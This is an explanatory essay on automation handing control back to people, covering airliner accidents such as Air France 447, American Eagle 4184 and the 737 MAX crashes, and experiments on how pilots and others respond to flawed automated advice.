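The captain could see the airspeed falling, and it worried him, but little else looked wrong at first. His attitude indicator, the instrument for pitch and bank, showed level wings or a slight left bank, and the heading had changed by only about four degrees by 10:14. Apart from the airspeed, the only sign that control was getting worse was the wheel, which he was not holding and which, the NTSB noted, was not part of his regular instrument scan.

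From about 10:13:58 the attitude indicator showed a growing right bank, but the captain had fixed his attention on the airspeed indicator right beside it. The first officer noticed the bank and told him about it at around 10:14:50, when the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster.

Within three or four seconds the wheel had returned to center, which removed the correction the autopilot had been holding. The captain then turned the wheel to the right, at one point by 59 degrees, which added to the roll. He had not used the rudder. The airplane fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds, rolling completely over, and entered cloud. The pilots saw their attitude indicators spin and concluded that the instruments had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the airplane came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Two people suffered serious injuries,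 and large pieces of the tail were missing when the airplane landed in San Francisco.

The NTSB wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control." But it gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The timing supports both findings. For about 76 seconds after the flameout, the bank angle was not alarming. For the next 52 seconds, the attitude indicator showed the problem and the captain missed it. Decompensation explains the first period much better than the second.

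The lost engine did not make the accident inevitable either. The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two flights in the preceding days, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and continued. Boeing's training manual also had a procedure for an engine failure with the autopilot on. The pilot was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centered, then disconnect the autopilot and finish trimming by hand. In effect, the pilot was to use the wheel's position to judge how much the ailerons were correcting for the failed engine, and reduce that correction before taking over.

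### American Eagle flight 4184

The crash of American Eagle flight 4184 fits this pattern only superficially, because the flight recorder does not show the autopilot countering a growing load. On October 31, 1994, the ATR 72, a twin-engine propeller airliner, was circling near Roselawn, Indiana, in icing conditions while it waited to land in Chicago. The autopilot was flying the airplane when it abruptly disconnected. The airplane rolled out of control, and all 68 people aboard died.

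The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) traces the accident to a ridge of ice on top of the wing. Airliners like this one have inflatable rubber strips, called boots, along the front edge of the wing to break off ice. Large drops of freezing drizzle or rain had formed the ridge just ahead of the ailerons, too far back for the boots to remove it.

The ailerons on the ATR 72 have no hydraulic power. Normally the passing air pushes a deflected aileron back toward neutral. With the ridge in place, once the wing met the air at more than about five degrees, the flow broke away from the surface near the right aileron and the air pushed the aileron further out instead.

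For the last 24 minutes in the holding pattern, the crew had kept the flaps partly extended. These panels at the back of the wing add lift, and extending them had lowered the wing's angle to the air from five degrees to about zero, well below the angle at which the ice mattered. Then the airplane sped up as it began to descend, and a warning sounded because it was too fast for the flaps. The crew retracted them. The autopilot raised the nose to hold the selected rate of descent, and the angle climbed back toward five degrees.

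At 15:57:33 the angle of attack passed five degrees and the ailerons began to move. About half a second later they had swung almost to their full travel and the autopilot had disconnected, as it was designed to do whenever the ailerons moved faster than 3.6 degrees per second. The airplane rolled to 77 degrees. The pilots had begun to level it when the angle of attack rose above five degrees again and the force on the aileron reversed a second time. The airplane hit a soybean field about 25 seconds after the first roll began.

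The pilots knew there was ice. One mentioned it about nine minutes before the upset, and the first officer mentioned it again about two minutes before. They had turned on the de-icing system. But they could not see the ridge, and nothing in the cockpit could show that the drops were larger than those for which regulators had certified the airplane. The stall warning stayed silent because the angle of attack was still below its threshold. Their training had prepared them for ice to slow the airplane gradually, and earlier ATR incidents of this kind had involved a large, lasting loss of speed. On flight 4184 the recorder showed only two small increases in drag. The first unmistakable warning was the alarm that sounded when the autopilot disconnected.

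Flight 4184 ran out of safety margin. Ice had lowered the angle of attack at which the ailerons became unstable, and the flaps had kept the wing below that angle. Neither the autopilot's effort nor the airplane's behavior showed how little margin would remain once the crew raised the flaps. This was not decompensation in the strict sense, but the pilots experienced much the same thing, a long quiet period followed by a sudden and violent handover.

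The NTSB mainly blamed the manufacturer, ATR, for not fully disclosing what it knew about the effects of freezing precipitation, and the French aviation regulator for inadequate oversight. It also found that inadequate action by the US Federal Aviation Administration had contributed. The French regulator and ATR both petitioned the NTSB to reconsider the report, while the American pilots' union supported the report, according to the NTSB's reply to the petitions.

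### Showing effort and remaining reserve

An effort gauge, which displays the share of the controller's limit in use, can show that the controller is running out of capacity even while the error stays near zero. A more helpful version also estimates the time left by dividing the remaining reserve by the rate at which the controller is using it. In the worked example, the estimate at minute 8 is 0.2 ÷ 0.1, or two minutes. Software can use the same measurement to determine when to call for help.

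On flight 006, an alarm set at 80 percent of the autopilot's limit would have sounded by 10:13:10, at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached the limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. An estimate of the time left before the limit would have been much too short. The wheel had moved about 13 degrees in the previous half minute, and at that rate it would have covered the remaining three degrees in about seven seconds, but it took 33.

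It is harder to say whether the alarm would have saved the flight. The turning control wheel already showed how hard the autopilot was working, but the captain was attending to something else. An alarm would have been harder to miss, but he would still have had to understand it and reach for the rudder. The NTSB thought he would probably have noticed the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand, because he would have had to make the corrections himself. That is plausible, but it is an untested judgment about one pilot.

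The same report describes two landings, at Boston in 1982 and New York in 1984, in which airliners ran off the runway. Both times, the automatic throttle had held the speed well above what the crew had selected. The instruments showed the discrepancy, but the crews left the system on. Better information about what automation is doing does not help much if pilots are reluctant to switch it off.

Flight 4184 shows another limitation of a gauge of effort, which gives early warning only if effort rises before control fails. The ATR had a simple warning of sustained effort, a message to retrim the airplane in roll. In a 1992 brochure, ATR advised crews who met freezing rain to keep the autopilot on and watch for this message. The airline had not passed the brochure on to its pilots, but it would probably not have saved them. The NTSB found that the message came on only as the autopilot disconnected,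 too late to follow the advice. To display the margin that mattered here, the designers would have needed a way to detect the ridge of ice and calculate its effect on the ailerons.

Accident reports can provide only indirect evidence that it helps to show crews how hard the automation is working. Investigators can work out when a gauge of that effort would have warned the crew, but not how they would have responded. A proper test would compare how crews with and without the gauge handle the same emergency.

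Alarms may also sound mostly when nothing is wrong, because the emergencies they are meant for are rare. An autopilot may briefly use most of its range in turbulence without being in trouble. Suppose an effort alarm catches every real case, real cases occur on one flight in 100,000, and the alarm also sounds needlessly on one flight in 100. Crews will hear about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and many will learn to silence it without looking. A designer can reduce the false alarms by requiring the effort to stay high for, say, 20 seconds before the alarm sounds, but on flight 006 that delay would have taken up more than half of the 33 seconds between 10:13:10 and the limit.

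Each additional gauge also takes up space and attention. An airliner has separate automatic control of pitch, roll and thrust, and a process plant may have hundreds of control loops, too many for anyone to watch a gauge for each. It makes more sense to show a controller's effort where a disturbance can build slowly, the controller's limit is known, and a person has time to respond effectively. Roll control on the 747 met all three conditions. Boeing's procedure of centering the wheel with rudder trim needed no new display and also gave the autopilot back most of its range.

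## Aircraft accidents after sensors failed and automation handed back control

On the night of June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when the autopilot lost the airspeed readings it depended on and disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the airplane. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the airplane hit the sea, and all 228 people aboard died. A gauge showing how hard the autopilot was working would not have warned the crew, because the autopilot had only light turbulence to correct before it disconnected.

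The most detailed account of the accident is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents. The BEA recovered the flight recorders in May 2011, after a search of almost two years had located the wreckage 3,900 meters underwater.

### How ice corrupted the airspeed

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small heated tubes that point forward into the airflow. It calculates the speed from the difference between the pressure in the tubes and the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three sets of probes, and each set supplies a separate speed reading.

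Near tropical storms, the air at cruising altitude can hold many tiny ice crystals. They bounce off the outside of a probe, but some enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear them, they clog the tube and the measured pressure falls, as it would if the airplane slowed down. In the BEA's example of an A330 flying at 35,000 feet into a 30-knot headwind, a blockage that cuts the measured speed from 0.8 to 0.3 times the speed of sound lowers the indicated airspeed from 272 knots to 97 and the altitude reading by about 300 feet. The computed wind becomes a 249-knot tailwind. The tube usually clears within a minute or two.

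The flight-control computers guard against a bad reading by comparing the three speeds and using the middle one. If one differs too much from the others, they drop it and average the remaining two. If those two also differ too much, the computers drop both and switch to simpler rules for flying the airplane. They also make this switch if the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

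This arrangement works well with one faulty probe, but the three probes on flight 447 were all in the same cloud. Two of the measured speeds dropped sharply at almost the same moment, and the third followed a few seconds later. The designers had foreseen that several probes might ice up together and had included a check for it. They planned for the automation to hand control back to the pilots when this happened, which is the kind of task left over for people that Bainbridge had described in 1983.

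### What changed with the control law

The side-stick in an A330 sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces. Engineers call the rules for this calculation a control law. In normal law, the computers limit the airplane's pitch, bank, speed and structural load. They also limit its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal law, a pilot can hold the stick all the way back without stalling the airplane.

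On flight 447 the computers switched to a version of *alternate law*. Moving the stick forward or back still worked much as before, but the protection against stalling was gone, so a hard pull that would have been safe at 2:10:04 could stall the airplane a few seconds later. The pilots instead had a stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a chirping sound. At cruising speed, it sounds when the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees above normal. Moving the stick sideways now controlled the roll surfaces directly, which made the airplane respond in an unfamiliar way.

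### From the disconnection to the sea

The captain had left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02. The less experienced of the two copilots was flying from the right-hand seat. He was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of airplane, while the copilot monitoring him had 4,479.

When the autopilot disconnected, the airplane began to roll to the right. The pilot flying took over, moved the stick rapidly from side to side, and pulled it back. Within seconds, the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60 knots. All times in the table are in Coordinated Universal Time.

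| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the control law changes |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The left display is correct again, after 29 seconds, and shows 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins at about 37,500 feet |
| about 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree again, at 185 knots |
| about 2:11:42 | The captain returns |
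| about 2:11:45 | The speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops, after 54 seconds |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end |

By about 2:11:06 the ice had gone from the probes and every speed display was correct, but the airplane was now stalling. It had lost speed while climbing to about 38,000 feet, and the pilot was still pulling back. The automatic trim, which stays on in alternate law, had begun to move the horizontal tail toward nose-up. Over about a minute the tail went from 3 degrees to 13, where it stayed until the end of the flight.

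The stall warning stopped because the computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and silence the warning, when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. This safeguard is mainly meant to prevent false alarms when there is too little airflow to measure the angle. On flight 447 the measured speeds fell this low because the stall was so deep, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees and the airplane falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. About half a minute later the pilot correctly pushed the stick forward. The angle decreased, the speeds became valid, and the warning started again. This could mislead a crew, although on two later occasions the warning returned as he pulled back. The case is a good example of Doyle's "robust yet fragile", because a safeguard against false alarms silenced the warning during a real stall.

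### How the BEA explained the pilots' actions

The BEA set up a group of pilots, investigators, a doctor and a cognitive scientist to study why the crew acted as they did. The group found the first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand. The disconnection startled the pilot, his display showed a false loss of about 300 feet, and he had no practical training in flying by hand at high altitude. Why he kept pulling was much harder to explain. The BEA ruled out a badly adjusted seat. It suggested that controlling the roll may have absorbed him, or that he may have been half-consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted to make a few minutes earlier to get out of the clouds.

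Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. It had sounded twice, very briefly, just after the disconnection, which may have made it less believable. An altitude alert had also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The crew may also have relied on the common belief that this airplane could not stall, which was true only in normal law. The flying pilot may even have feared that they were going too fast, since he later said he had that impression, reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

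After the automation handed back control, the displays gave the crew little help and still offered guidance, some of it harmful. No message indicated that the speeds were unreliable, and one message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to steer, disappeared when the speeds failed and came back by itself whenever two of the speed readings agreed. When the continuous stall warning began, the bars indicated that the nose should go slightly higher. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but the crew never began that procedure.

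The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. But he could not easily see what the other man was doing with his side-stick, and once the nose came down a little, he went back to diagnosing the fault. Trying to help, he switched the source of the speed shown on his colleague's display, which kept the wrong speed there for longer.

Much of this is informed guesswork about what two men were thinking. The BEA's simulation of the airplane is firmer evidence. If the pilot flying had done nothing, the airplane would have gradually rolled, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The simulation covers only the first 49 seconds after the disconnection, and somebody would still have had to level the wings. But it shows that the airplane was flyable when the autopilot disconnected, and that the crew's inputs took it out of its safe range.

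### Other crews with the same failure

The BEA also studied thirteen flights on which A330s or the closely related A340s had lost reliable airspeed while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and on twelve the control law changed for the rest of the flight. The longest continuous loss of valid speed lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, several times as long as the loss on flight 447's left display. All thirteen aircraft stayed within their safe operating range, and apart from a few deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

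The BEA found no sign that any of these crews followed the procedure that the Air France crew missed. Four crews did not recognize that the speeds were unreliable. The stall warning went off on nine of the flights, and in a wider set of seventeen reports and statements, many crews said they had thought it inconsistent with the situation. In most cases doubting it did no harm, because turbulence had briefly pushed the angle of attack over the threshold. The surviving crews generally kept the airplane at its cruising attitude or descended to gain margin.

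Two of the crews re-engaged the autopilot when two airspeed readings matched but were both wrong. Iced probes can give matching false readings, and an autopilot that uses them may make movements unsuited to the airplane's real speed.

The closest match to flight 447 is a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003, which the BEA described separately because it had no crew report. At least two probes iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. The nose rose to 13 degrees, higher than in flight 447's first ten seconds. But when the stall warning sounded, the TAM crew pushed the nose down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The loads on the aircraft ranged from almost twice normal gravity to slightly below zero.

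Missing the procedure and doubting the stall warning cannot by themselves explain the crash, since many crews in the comparison did both and landed safely. Flight 447 differed because its pilot kept pulling back on the sidestick. The comparison also suggests that the industry was relying on a procedure that crews hardly ever used, which left it exposed to a single crew reacting badly.

The BEA does not assign blame. Its summary of the causes begins with the iced probes, and the other five items all concern what the crew did or failed to do. On May 21, 2026, however, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. A lower court had acquitted both three years earlier, as Reuters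 reported in The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case*. Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and the investigating judges' decision in 2019 to dismiss the case. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

### Automation that kept acting on bad data

On flight 447 the computers discarded the bad readings and gave up control. Eight months earlier, the computers on another A330 had acted on bad readings instead. On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began to send false spikes in the angle of attack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the flight-control computers normally filtered out such spikes by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a false value could get through if another spike was present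 just as that period ended. This happened twice, and each time the computers, which were in normal law, pushed the nose down as they would if the airplane were approaching a stall. In the first dive the captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the airplane did not respond, and it lost 650 feet. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts.

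Flight 447 lost the same protection that threw people against the ceiling on flight 72. Designers can make the computers act on fewer false readings by having them reject suspicious data sooner, but the computers will then hand control to the pilots more often.

Two Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved software with much less protection against a bad sensor. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high. It relied on only one sensor at a time. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, so switching off the autopilot did not stop it. Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals.

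On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators, MCAS lowered the nose more than twenty times. The captain countered it with the trim switches on his control wheel until he handed control to the first officer, who used them less. The airplane dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The day before, another crew had flown the same airplane with the same fault. They cut the electrical power to the trim motor, which stopped MCAS, and continued to Jakarta. Unlike the crew of flight 610, they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help them.

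On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. Boeing had by then told airlines to cut power to the motor that tilts the horizontal stabilizer if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down, and the crew did so. But the airplane was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer with the hand wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures and that the Ethiopian report included too little about their performance.

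Pilots could override MCAS, but only if they recognized what was happening amid several alarms and chose the right switches before the airplane was flying too fast to trim by hand. How much an off switch helps therefore depends on how much time and information the crew have.

### Two recent Airbus events

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa. According to the preliminary American data in the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the dive lasted four to five seconds "before autopilot corrected", so the recovery came from the autopilot, which was still on, and not from the pilots.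 The fault was apparently in one of the elevator aileron computers, which move control surfaces on the tail and wings.

Airbus traced the problem to one version of the computer's software. It warned airlines that solar flares could make computers with this software malfunction, according to an alert quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. On November 28, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected and that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update, which suggests that the update had introduced the weakness. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 airplanes, of which about 550 might need the change, at an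 estimated labor cost of $255 each.

The regulators acted on what could have happened. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, describes the worst case as an elevator movement that could exceed the airplane's structural limits, but it calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Less than a month after a 100-foot dive, the industry was changing the equipment across the fleet. Before flight 447, by contrast, Air France pilots had received information about earlier cases of iced probes, but the BEA concluded that this had not been enough to make crews treat the loss of airspeed as a risk to plan for.

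British Airways flight 919 may be a better example of a crew rescuing an airplane. On July 6, 2026, the A320 was approaching London Heathrow from Düsseldorf when an air-data unit failed. According to the preliminary British data in the BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, the failure triggered a stall warning, and the crew flew the airplane in alternate law and declared an urgency. At 3,000 feet a second stall warning sounded, followed by a "possible aggressive recovery". The crew then declared an emergency and landed safely.

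Aero Corner's *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* compared the event with flight 447 and credited that accident with making unreliable airspeed a standard part of pilots' recurrent training. It added that the British crew faced a real case at low altitude and brought the airplane back. This account may prove right, but Cove's *British Airways Heathrow near miss sparks investigation* mentioned reports of a cockpit mistake, and Travel Radar reported that British investigators had classified the event as a loss of control in flight. The crew may have rescued the airplane from a situation they had let develop, if the second warning was real. If the failed unit produced a false warning, a violent recovery at 3,000 feet may have been the most dangerous part of the flight. The reference to a single failed unit is also puzzling, because an A330's computers would outvote one bad speed and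 stay in normal law. Something else may have gone wrong, or the A320's design may explain the difference.

### What the reports leave uncounted

Accident reports rarely show what would have happened if the crew had not acted. The simulation of flight 447 is a partial exception, and in it the aircraft did better without the crew's actions.

The BEA's thirteen flights all landed safely, but they don't give a reliable success rate. The BEA chose only flights for which it had both recorded data and a crew report, so the sample could not have included a crash that killed the crew. It also left out several other known events for lack of information. Even a fair sample of thirteen would be too small for a reliable estimate. If one such failure in five ended in a crash, the chance of thirteen safe landings in a row would still be 0.8^13, or about 5.5 percent.

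Reports are much better at showing what made the difference between two similar flights. The TAM and Air France crews both pulled the nose up after their probes froze, but only the TAM crew pushed it down when the stall warning sounded. The two Lion Air crews flew the same airplane with the same broken sensor on consecutive days. Such pairs are rare, and the paired flights also differ in other ways, but they come closer to an experiment than a single crash does.

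A successful rescue can also go largely unrecorded. After landing in Jakarta, the first Lion Air crew reported some of the faulty readings in the maintenance log, but not that the stall warning had run continuously or that they had cut the power to the trim motor. The mechanics worked on the logged faults, tested the systems and released the airplane. The next crew, on flight 610, took off without knowing how the previous one had kept it in the air. If flight 610 had not crashed, hardly anyone outside the airline would have heard about the rescue.

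## How people decide when an automated adviser is wrong

In an experiment, researchers can give several people the same bad advice and compare their decisions with those of people who received none, a comparison that accident reports usually lack. This is easiest when the automation recommends an action and a person makes the decision. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, call that person the typical "safety valve" for a brittle tool. Designers who rely on this arrangement assume that an expert with the final say will notice when the tool is wrong, an assumption Bainbridge had already doubted in 1983.

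### Thirty pilots and one bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this assumption with 30 airline pilots, who had flown 9,300 hours on average as commercial pilots. The pilots used a program for changing a flight's route in midair, for example to avoid a storm. It showed current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and it calculated the time and fuel for up to four routes. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

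- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes point by point, and the computer filled in details such as fuel and arrival time.
- In the request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these functions, and it also displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

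After training, every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud. In the third case, thunderstorms covered a wide area between Cheyenne and San Antonio. The automatic version suggested going east, between two severe storms that might merge, because the program treated the forecast as certain. The researchers had chosen the case because it exposed this flaw, and they considered a western route clearly better. The request version suggested the eastern route if the pilot allowed no turbulence or precipitation, and the western one if he allowed a little of each.

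| Version | Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says more dramatically that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but the counts were four pilots and one. If the design made no difference, and five of these twenty pilots would have accepted that route with either version, random assignment would still split them at least as unevenly as four to one about 30 percent of the time. The result is suggestive, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

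Pilots who saw the automatic version's suggestion did better than it would have done on its own. It would have sent every flight east, and six of the ten pilots rejected that suggestion. But pilots who had to draw their own routes did better still, at least in this case.

The sketching pilots did worse in the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet with a line of storms across its path. The storm to the south looked smaller, but a southern route met headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north, as did nine of the ten with the request version. Layton and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant, but only narrowly. In the third case, one sketching pilot went east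 around the entire storm system and used 24 percent more fuel than on the western route.

### Why pilots accepted the suggestion

The table shows that pilots with the automatic version explored alternatives more often than anyone else, which is evidence against the explanation that they trusted the computer blindly. One of them compared the suggested route with the original, then sketched a western route of his own. He rejected it because the forecast included moderate turbulence on its last third, and took the computer's eastern route. In the debriefing he said he preferred the western one.

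Several pilots reasoned this way. They rejected the western route on a single criterion instead of comparing the two routes overall. They noticed no other plausible route, so they accepted the suggested one, and they showed no sign of considering that the storms around it might not follow the forecast.

Only one sketching pilot chose the poor route between the two storms. He had no computer suggestion to fall back on, but he used a similar shortcut. He chose one point at a time, rejecting whichever next step looked closer to a storm, and never compared the whole eastern and western routes. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. People evidently take this kind of shortcut without a computer. When the computer did suggest a route, the suggestion mattered because it was the route left after a pilot had rejected his own.

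The first case helps explain why the pilots with suggestions thought less about uncertainty. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion chose the computer's route around the northern side of a storm, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. Six of the other eight sketching pilots stayed farther north. To draw a route, a pilot had to zoom in and decide where to turn back toward the destination, right beside the forecast storm. While doing this, some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots who looked at a finished route on a national map did not have to make this decision. The computer's route was reasonable this time, so using it did no harm. The researchers had not expected the difference, because they too had overlooked the uncertainty in this forecast.

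This account rests on what a few pilots said while they worked, which may leave out much of their reasoning. If it is right, though, warning people against blind trust will not help much, because they already check the suggestion against alternatives but do it badly. Layton and colleagues proposed instead that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them. They had not tested this, and they cautioned that pilots might fixate on the routes the computer offered and miss a better one.

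### Later experiments

In 1997, Smith, McCoy and Layton reported on 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, the report on the dispatchers, describes their experiment as identical to the one with pilots. The 1997 paper concludes that a tool's early suggestion influences both how people assess the situation and how they evaluate alternatives, which can push them strongly toward a poor decision when the tool is wrong. The effect seemed to weaken when people explored the problem themselves before seeing the computer's answer.

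*Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, tested whether this holds in another field. Eighteen members of the US Army and Air Force worked through three scenarios using Weasel, a program that lists the ways an enemy might position its forces. In one scenario, the list left out every arrangement in which the enemy guarded all the approaches. The average quality of the participants' answers did not fall, but some participants repeated the omission. The paper gives their number as three in one place and five in others. Three of the five were experts, and the study had only five experts in all.

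Four of the five copiers had worked out their own answers before they saw Weasel's, so working alone first had not protected them. But this is weak evidence about whether the order matters, because two of the experiment's three procedures had people work alone first. About two-thirds of the copiers would have done so even if the order made no difference. Hayes and colleagues also suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky recommendation, which is plausible because a person can add to a list without rejecting anything on it.

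The closest modern equivalent of the 1994 study has a clearer result. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 professional pilots a tool for choosing another airport when a flight cannot reach its destination. Eight pilots used each of four versions. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg's airport about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, but did not account for the other flights that would divert there and fill it. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool used only the information shown in its table, which did not include traffic. The pilots were under no time pressure.

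One of the eight pilots without AI support chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six of the eight who received recommendations. By the researchers' one-sided test, a gap this large would arise about 2 percent of the time if recommendations had no effect. The size of the effect is much less certain, with an estimated sixfold increase in risk and a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a slight decrease to a 39-fold increase. Some pilots in the study looked at their own options first and took the recommendation when none satisfied them, much as Layton's pilots had done.

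Removing the recommendation did not clearly solve the problem. Another version only highlighted possible drawbacks of each airport, and four of its eight users still chose Hanover without considering traffic. This version marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. Many pilots considered the runways usable but found the red hard to ignore. A group of eight is too small to show whether this version was better than the one with recommendations, or worse than no AI.

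Zhang and colleagues also found how hard it can be to design bad advice. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and the European mainland, and the tool recommended Casablanca. Four pilots consulted beforehand had said they would avoid Casablanca and fly to Faro or back to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 participants chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with no AI support, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer. Without the group that had no AI support, the researchers might have mistaken sound judgment for excessive trust in the tool.

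### Measuring what survives bad advice

Counting how many people follow one bad suggestion does not show how much worse they perform because of it, or whether they recover. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a Resilience Stress Test for this purpose. The tester measures performance, makes the AI's advice worse, and then measures performance again over several periods. Let q₀ be performance before the change and qₖ performance in the *k*-th of K equal periods after it. Retained function is

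FR = 1 − (1/K) × Σ max(0, 1 − qₖ/q₀)

Each term in the sum is the shortfall in one period as a share of earlier performance, and an improvement counts as zero shortfall. If performance never drops, FR is 1.

Liu applied the test to existing data from five experiments with 1,074 participants in total. In the first, 100 people chose chess moves with advice from an AI. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent after the twentieth of 30 trials. That group's share of good final choices was 0.696 in the ten trials before the change, 0.208 in the next five and 0.328 in the last five. The shortfalls are 1 − 0.208/0.696 = 0.701 and 1 − 0.328/0.696 = 0.529. Their average is 0.615, so FR is 1 − 0.615 = 0.385. The players' choices before they saw the advice barely changed, which suggests that the advice caused the drop.

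However, the formula combines the loss of good advice with the harm done by bad advice. A player who could find a good move half the time alone, and who ignored the AI once it deteriorated, would score only 0.5/0.696, or about 0.72. The missing 0.28 would come entirely from the loss of good advice.

Three of the other experiments avoid this problem because participants answered both before and after they saw the advice. The table covers only cases in which the advice was wrong.

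| Task | Participants | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Trip planning | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% |

In trip planning, accuracy after bad advice ranged from 21 to 72 percent across six versions of the task. Most of the difference came from how hard the questions were, rather than how well people resisted the advice. Accuracy had varied in much the same way in people's first answers, before they saw the advice.

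In the fifth experiment, some of the 249 participants received a tutorial between two sets of logic problems. Among people who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial reduced that misjudgment by about a third. It did not noticeably improve their answers when the AI was wrong. The estimated change was a drop of 1.4 percentage points, although the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 8.9 to a gain of 6.

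The dermatologists, who averaged 15.5 years of experience, resisted bad advice better than the people who judged art. They kept 85 percent of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong, compared with 67 percent. But they also resisted good advice, correcting only 10 percent of their own mistakes when the AI was right, compared with 31 percent. These were different people doing different tasks, so Liu treats the comparison as descriptive. Among the participants who judged art, those who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to do worse when it was right, with a correlation of −0.42. This relationship was weaker among the dermatologists.

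General distrust is a poor defense against bad advice, as a rough calculation shows. The advice on art was right in 19 of 24 cases, or 79 percent. Bad advice lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Suppose good advice raised it by 10. The average gain would be 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 17, or a little over 4 points. People who gave all advice half as much weight would halve both the harm and the benefit, for an average gain of about 2 points. To do better, they would have to know when to be suspicious, which is why some designers want tools to display a confidence level with their advice.

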